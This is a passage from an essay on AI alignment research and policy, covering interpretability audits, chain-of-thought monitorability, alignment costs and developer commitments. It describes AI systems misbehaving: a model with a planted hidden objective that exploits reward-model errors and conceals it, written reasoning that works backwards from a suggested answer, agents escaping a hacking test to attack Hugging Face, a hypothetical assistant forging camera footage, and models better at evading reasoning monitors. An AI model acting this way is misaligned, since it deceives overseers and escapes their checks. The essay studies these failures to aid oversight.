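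The method can also expose written reasoning that misdescribes what the model did. The team asked for a calculation that included the cosine of 23,423 and ended with multiplying by 5, and told the model that a person had got 4 as the final answer. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get this number. When the team suggested a different final answer, the model's supposed calculation changed to fit.

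These examples were chosen from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why the model attended to the suggested answer. The team also had a clear guess about what it would find in the cosine example, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault would lack.

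The number of features is another obstacle. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that researchers had found over 30 million features in another Anthropic model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By those estimates, they had found at most about 3%. He also expected there to be millions of circuits, and people had traced only a small number by hand.

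### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

An auditor doesn't need to explain a whole model if the dangerous part stands out. In an auditing game, one group of researchers secretly gives a model a fault and another group tries to find it. Olah's team at OpenAI played an early version with image classifiers. Someone might alter a network to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A colleague then had to identify the change by examining the network's internals, without seeing its mistakes.

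Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played the game with a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model with a reward model, a second network that predicts, sometimes wrongly, how highly people would rate each reply. The red team first trained its model on invented documents about reward models' mistakes, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes and penalized it for mentioning them.

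The model went on to exploit reward-model mistakes that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself, and the model added such a verse about 85% of the time. It had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, since separately learned habits would not have included this one.

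Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the red team had done, and three of them found the objective. Amodei reports that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively, though other methods also helped.

Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By a standard statistical calculation, the true rate could be anywhere between about 20% and 99%. The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it can't show how often auditors would report an objective in a model that had none. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model so that other researchers can test auditing methods on it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

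Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective worked and found that the model had made it part of the assistant's character. They tested 100 short conversations between a person and the assistant, and a feature representing the reward models' mistakes was active in all of them, whatever the subject. When they presented the same questions as plain text, the feature was active in only one.

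They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppressing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Tells someone asking about law schools to call the emergency number | 42% | 6% |
| Tells the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Names chocolate as the best one-word soup ingredient | Yes | No, answers "vegetables" |

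This is better evidence of a readable goal than the small circuits in sparse networks, because the features affected several kinds of behaviour in the way the goal would predict. Adding chocolate to recipes was a partial exception. The red team had trained that behaviour directly, and the graph showed that most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features. The behaviour was therefore partly a habit separate from the goal, and it might persist even if an engineer removed the goal completely.

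Nobody knows whether goals that arise by accident are as easy to find. The red team's documents described each mistake explicitly, which may have led the model to form one clear concept of them. A goal that built up over months of training on many tasks could be spread more widely.

### Whether stronger networks are easier to read

Olah hypothesizes that networks' concepts become clearer as the networks approach human ability and more alien as they surpass it. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he noticed that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker one. He thought weak networks lacked the capacity to represent the right concepts, so they used confused ones instead.

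Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses some of the same features for an idea whether the text is in English or another language, and it does so more than a smaller, less capable model. These two comparisons are weak evidence of a trend, and neither involves a system near human level in all areas.

Clear concepts can still be too numerous to follow. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and towards partial methods that it could test on practical problems. This counts against Olah's hope that people could translate a whole network into code they understand, because a leading team with strong reasons to want such a translation chose to work on other methods. It doesn't refute his claim about how clear each concept is.

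Amodei was more optimistic in the same year. He bet that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would work like a medical scan that reliably diagnoses problems in very advanced AI, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, the most capable systems would exist for years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems.

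### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack is the most serious public evidence about how trained agents behave when they are free to act.

The test required hacking, so the attack is weaker evidence about how agents behave on ordinary tasks. The attack was also a failure of the whole design, since the program around the agents was meant to keep them inside the test and did not.

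One attack counts against the view that present training methods already align capable agents well enough to rely on. It doesn't show how often agents attack, because journalists don't report the enormous number of tasks that agents complete without attacking anyone.

### Whether success would carry over to smarter systems

Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect disaster if developers fixed all this and their models passed every audit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, builds on MIRI's point that developers can practise only where they would survive failure, but their methods have to work on the first system strong enough to overpower its developers.

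Engineers often extrapolate successfully, so the argument needs a reason to expect failure at that point. Yudkowsky and Soares think greater ability gives a system new options, and that these options cause goals that used to lead to the same behaviour to lead to different behaviour. For example, suppose two assistants look after a greenhouse, and one wants healthy seedlings while the other wants its owner's approval. As long as neither can deceive the owner, both water the plants, and nobody can tell them apart by their conduct. Once they are able to forge the camera footage, the second assistant forges it. Soares has called such a breakdown a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities extend to new situations but its alignment does not.

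The argument is about which of the two assistants cares that the owner wants live seedlings, since both would understand this perfectly well. Some people reply that a smarter system will understand human values better, which is surely true but does not show that it will care about them.

Christiano's reply is stronger. He thinks researchers can deliberately produce many of the relevant failures in weaker systems and measure whether a remedy works. Even if models do learn to behave well in training in order to deceive, he thinks it more likely than not that researchers could study this in the same way. The model with the planted objective is an early example. Its answers to questions concealed the objective, but three teams found it.

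Researchers could test part of the disagreement by developing a remedy only on weak models, then applying it unchanged to much stronger ones. If it kept working over several large increases in ability, it would be harder to defend the expectation that remedies will suddenly fail. If it failed each time and had to be repaired, Yudkowsky and Soares's case would look much stronger, because they say there will be no chance to make repairs at the end.

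No series of such tests can include a real chance to escape. Interpretability might help, because the two greenhouse assistants differ internally before they behave differently. The kind of estimator ARC wants would also help if it could calculate from the weights how often a system would take an opportunity it has never had.

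## How research could steer developers toward alignable designs

If researchers found a design that was easier to align, or a way to make ordinary networks safer, they would still have to get developers to use it. A few companies train the largest models, and each has investors, schedules and competitors.

### Supplying ideas for others to build on

MIRI described most of its work as "seeding the field" with ideas that might draw AI research towards alignable designs. It wanted whoever eventually built a general intelligence to have more understandable and reliable techniques to choose from than existed when MIRI was writing. For this to happen, MIRI had to find useful theories, other researchers had to turn them into techniques, and developers had to prefer those techniques, but MIRI controlled only the first step.

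In 2017 the head of technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, which had given MIRI a grant, published his doubts about MIRI's research on agent design. He estimated that if the research matured and there was little other alignment work, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research that might serve the same purpose.

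One reason was that he had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI, had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, which he considered a much weaker benefit. But seeding is supposed to provide inspiration, so their comments count slightly in MIRI's favour.

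His other main reason was that few AI researchers had taken up the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own advisers about five of MIRI's papers, and concluded that the research had little potential compared with other technical work on the same risks. He admitted that a lack of interest can be misleading, since he thought MIRI had made a very significant advance in decision theory that few professional philosophers had championed. Academics showed little interest in MIRI's approach to designing agents, but they did take up other problems it had proposed, including corrigibility and how to specify values.

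In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and the public and policymakers had taken its warnings more seriously than it expected. Its new policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One colleague disagreed and expected more from technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision makers.

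Developers built models that write out their reasoning, as MIRI had hoped, but their reason was that it made the models better at hard problems.

### Making understanding the best way to improve a model

Olah wanted more researchers to understand their models for the same reason. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, machine-learning researchers mostly try many techniques and keep whatever scores best on a benchmark. With what he called deliberate design, they would find out why a model works and use that knowledge to build a better one.

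Suppose a network that predicts frost in a greenhouse often fails on foggy mornings. A team could train 50 variants and keep the most accurate. A team with good interpretability tools might instead discover that the network mistakes fog on the camera lens for ice, and add a humidity sensor. If the second method usually produced better models, even developers who cared only about performance would have to study how their models work internally.

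Olah also expected deliberate design to change what engineers consider normal. People who have only seen bridges made of piled-up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have seen someone analyse a bridge's structure, they will notice when nobody has analysed one.

The plan required researchers to change what they worked on, and universities to reward them for it. Hiring and promotion in machine learning depended largely on papers that set new benchmark records. Olah therefore founded Distill, an online journal, to give academic standing to explanations and interactive diagrams. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who had experience working out how complicated natural systems function.

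After about five years, the editors stopped publishing the journal. In Distill (2021), they wrote that they no longer believed a journal made much difference to academic credit, because open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared and a journal didn't sway conservative ones. The main obstacle for authors was that such articles took a lot of effort and an unusual mix of skills. Volunteer editors had spent more than 50 hours on some early submissions, and several burned out. The editors planned a one-year break, but they now describe the hiatus as indefinite and accept no submissions.

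This is evidence against using a journal to change academic incentives, but it is little evidence either way on whether deliberate design works. Interpretability grew anyway, and by 2025 Amodei could point to teams at several major AI companies, start-ups, nonprofits and universities. He also gave companies a commercial reason to invest in it. If the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, they can't use an opaque network to make them, so a company whose model can be explained could win their business. Amodei said Anthropic would try to gain such an advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves.

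For Olah's plan to work, a team that understands its model must also build a better successor than a team with the same budget that doesn't. The researchers who traced circuits at Anthropic and OpenAI were explaining finished models, and neither team reported using its findings to design a more capable one.

### When the same discovery makes AI more capable

Olah accepts that deliberate design would also speed up AI if it produced better models. He thinks the main question is whether deliberate design can beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network structures and keeps the best. If it can, AI will advance faster, but developers will understand more of what they build. If it can't, interpretability will still be useful for auditing and will have done little to speed up AI. Olah bets that the benefits outweigh the harm.

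Bostrom calls the underlying policy differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, suppose dangerous AI would arrive in ten years and a reliable way to align it in twelve. A discovery that shortens these times to nine and ten years reduces the dangerous period between them from two years to one. A discovery that shortens them to eight and eleven years lengthens that period to three years, even though alignment also arrives sooner.

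Nobody can know these numbers in advance, but it helps to ask who could use a discovery while ignoring its safety benefits. An explanation of why one arrangement of layers learns faster than another could directly help someone build a more capable model. A test for a hidden goal is harder to use that way. By this standard, auditing tools are a safer investment than deliberate design, but they give developers less reason to change their architecture.

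### Why developers keep the designs they have

A promising design can also lose to one that is no better but suits the chips and software developers already have. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery. For example, researchers were training neural networks by gradient descent in the 1980s, but the method took over only after 2012, once they could train large networks on graphics chips originally made for video games.

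Today's chips put sparse networks at a disadvantage. Sparse networks can't use the H100's fast arithmetic on solid blocks of numbers, so they need to get by with about a sixteenth of the operations to match an ordinary network's speed. Chip makers could build chips better suited to sparse networks, but they have little reason to while nearly all their customers run ordinary ones.

Past investment similarly discourages a company from switching to a different kind of network. Although in theory the company should ignore money it can't recover, that money has paid for data centres, software and staff suited to one kind of network, so another year with that kind is much cheaper than the first year with a different one. A company that switches also loses time to competitors that don't.

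Holtman thinks research fashion matters too. Suppose people ask for an AI that chooses advertisements without breaking the law, for example by never showing gambling advertisements to minors. Programmers could write the laws as rules by hand, using a technique whose popularity peaked in the 1980s. Holtman expects a machine-learning researcher to propose teaching a neural network to turn laws into rules instead, which would leave the demand unmet until the project succeeded. Language models have made such a project more realistic since he wrote in 2021, but his advice is still useful. People outside the field can ask for a particular structure that engineers already know how to build, instead of leaving the choice to researchers' interests.

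### How long a more expensive design stays behind

The effect of an alignment tax depends partly on how fast AI methods improve. Suppose an ordinary design has just reached a certain level of ability, and a readable one needs $k$ times as much computing power to match it. If better methods divide the computing power needed for any given ability by $r$ each year, a developer with the same budget will reach that level with the readable design after

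$$T = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r}$$

years, because that is when $r^T = k$.

The table applies this to some measured and proposed overheads. The smallest is for OpenAI's monitoring of its own models, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The values of 3 and 6 for $r$ are illustrative assumptions.

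| Source of the cost | $k$ | Delay if $r = 3$ | Delay if $r = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring | 1.2 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Building an explanation during training, as ARC hopes | 2 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Weight-sparse networks, lower estimate | 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| Weight-sparse networks, upper estimate | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Researchers can also estimate the value of lowering the tax. If $r$ is 3, each halving saves about eight months, whether the tax starts at 1,000 or at 4.

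The formula assumes that both developers have the same fixed budget, that ability depends only on computing power and efficiency, and that both designs improve at the same rate. Growing budgets shorten the delay. If $r$ is 3 and both budgets also quadruple every year, the readable design gains twelvefold a year, and a hundredfold tax delays it by about 1.9 years. The tax itself stays the same, because the competitor still gets a hundred times as much out of the same computing power.

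The least realistic assumption is that both designs improve equally fast. Suppose thousands of engineers improve ordinary networks threefold a year, while a few dozen improve readable ones twofold. Readable networks would then take 6.6 years to reach the level of today's ordinary networks, and their disadvantage would have grown from 100-fold to about 1,500-fold. If Olah is right about deliberate design, readable networks could instead improve faster than ordinary ones. If they improved sixfold a year against threefold, they would eliminate a 100-fold disadvantage in the same 6.6 years.

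### What developers promised about readable reasoning

The chain of thought is a good test of whether developers will spend more to keep a model understandable, because their models already produce one. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a more powerful model with a shorter one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. OpenAI's researchers also attributed part of the recent loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save on computing.

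In their 2025 position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked very little of developers. They recommended that developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" (quoted in Galetti, 2026, *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*), but a company can consider the impact and go ahead anyway. They also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, co-wrote the paper.

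OpenAI has done much of the monitorability measurement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability during training and before release. The company has also tried not to supervise its models' reasoning directly.

The measurements have not stopped OpenAI from releasing models that are harder to monitor. The company considers it undesirable for a model to be able to change how it writes its reasoning when asked. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied with such requests 60.9% of the time and its predecessor 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

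Hashim explains that some researchers objected even to Astra's limited use of loops because they wanted a norm that no company ever gives up monitorability for performance. Such a norm is easier to defend than a limit on how much monitorability a company may give up. If Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, another company could build a model within a factor of two of Astra's depth, and after five such steps a model could be 32 times as deep as GPT-4 without any company having made a large change.

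Employees can remind a company of its promises, but the company can dismiss them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety department, including Korbak and Balesni. According to Understanding AI, the three had been raising concerns about whether people would still be able to follow the models' reasoning. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to object to an architecture.

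Developers' broader safety policies date from 2023, when METR introduced the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve such policies. OpenAI has recently added safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people.

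A safety case could influence design more than a promise to consider monitorability. If a company must show before a large training run that it would notice the model trying to sabotage its work, and its argument relies on reading the chain of thought, engineers who want to add more loops must find other evidence for that claim. This works only if someone is willing to reject a weak argument, which is difficult when the company is judging its own.

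Outside evaluators may help. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Among other things, they will test the claim that monitors could detect any reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

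### What rules ask of a design

Few public rules mention readable reasoning. The clearest provision is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Constantin, it turns the position paper's request for monitorability reports into a filing to the EU's AI Office. Officials could use these filings to track monitorability from one model to the next, but the duty to report a decline does not oblige developers to prevent it.

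Developers respond to such rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the EU code and a Californian transparency law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Such requirements treat readable and unreadable designs alike unless they also demand evidence that is easier to get from readable ones.

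The White House commitment that six technology companies signed that month also favors no particular design. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its four points: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The commitment is not legally binding, and none of its points covers readable reasoning. A standards body could be more specific. Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

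Rules can affect architecture when they require something that only some designs can provide. Holtman notes that if a regulator makes a company explain to job applicants how it avoids unfair bias, the company often has to use older techniques that people can audit. This works because the decision is narrow and applicants can see whether the company has given them an explanation.

Such a rule is harder to write for a general-purpose model. Amodei argued in 2025 that governments shouldn't yet require companies to scan their models with interpretability tools, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. If a law merely required a chain of thought, developers could easily comply with text that had little to do with the answer. A better law might limit how many dependent steps a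 model can complete without writing anything down. Regulators could test this on problems like the nine-step calculation.

### Buying time

A developer with a lead of $T$ years can use a safer design without falling behind if the design's tax is at most $r^T$. Amodei thought that well-enforced controls on exporting chips to China could give the United States and its allies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it for interpretability. A two-year lead would cover a ninefold tax if $r$ is 3, or a 36-fold tax if $r$ is 6. Either is plenty for monitoring but too little for today's sparse networks. The developer also needs this lead over every serious competitor, and export controls don't slow down other American companies.

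A limit that applied to every developer would be more useful. If ordinary networks stopped at today's level, a readable design that needs 100 times as much compute to match them would catch up in 4.2 years, provided that its efficiency tripled each year ($r = 3$) and every developer obeyed the limit. Without the limit, it would stay 4.2 years behind.

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki similarly suggested that developers agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Such a limit would not prescribe an architecture, but it would give companies a financial reason to pay for research on understanding and monitoring AI, since they couldn't build more capable models without reaching the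 milestone.

He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. A model that has narrowed the possibilities to ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI reports the logarithm, and lower is better:

| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 |
| A model that began solving open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 |
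| Where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 |

Pachocki's post acknowledges several weaknesses. Companies use different data, and a long chain of thought makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore make its systems much more dangerous through further training while staying within the limit. *The Vanguard USA* consulted the post and a press report and found no other developer agreeing to the proposal in either. However, HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, expressed support and gave a figure of 0.819 for one of his company's models. This transparency is useful, but it falls short of a promise to stop.

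Amodei's plan for slowing AI, published in September, faces similar difficulties. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be easiest for countries to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI much harder. The halt that MIRI wants is even more demanding.

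Companies have given up some speed for safety when something went wrong. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to deploy, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and accepted what Help Net Security describes as significant costs and delays to its research. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But these pauses are far shorter than the years a hundredfold tax would require, and OpenAI used them to strengthen security, monitoring and testing for the kind of model it already had.

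### When AI systems propose the next design

Research will be less able to steer developers toward alignable designs if AI systems, rather than people, choose the designs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

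An AI that searches for better designs will usually favour the qualities that its instructions and score reward. If the score covers only ability and cost, the AI has an incentive to propose more loops and shorter chains of thought. Changes that each seem harmless can also add up to invalidate people's explanation of the model. Suppose each change independently has a 90% chance of leaving that explanation intact. After 20 such changes, the chance that it still holds is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

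Developers could refuse any change to a design until someone has updated the explanation of how it works and checked it. They would lose some good ideas, and the loss would compound. If ordinary designs become three times as efficient each year and the rule blocks half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, the readable design improves by a factor of only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, each year. Even if it started out as efficient as its competitors, it would be about 16 times less efficient after five years and 100 times less efficient after about eight and a half.

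AI could reduce this work by writing and checking the explanations, so developers could accept more changes. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up with the progress it could bring to the first stage of training. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in that stage could begin as soon as 2027. Before then, developers who want to keep their designs understandable would need to set rules for accepting changes, because reconstructing an explanation after hundreds of changes will be much harder than updating it after each one.
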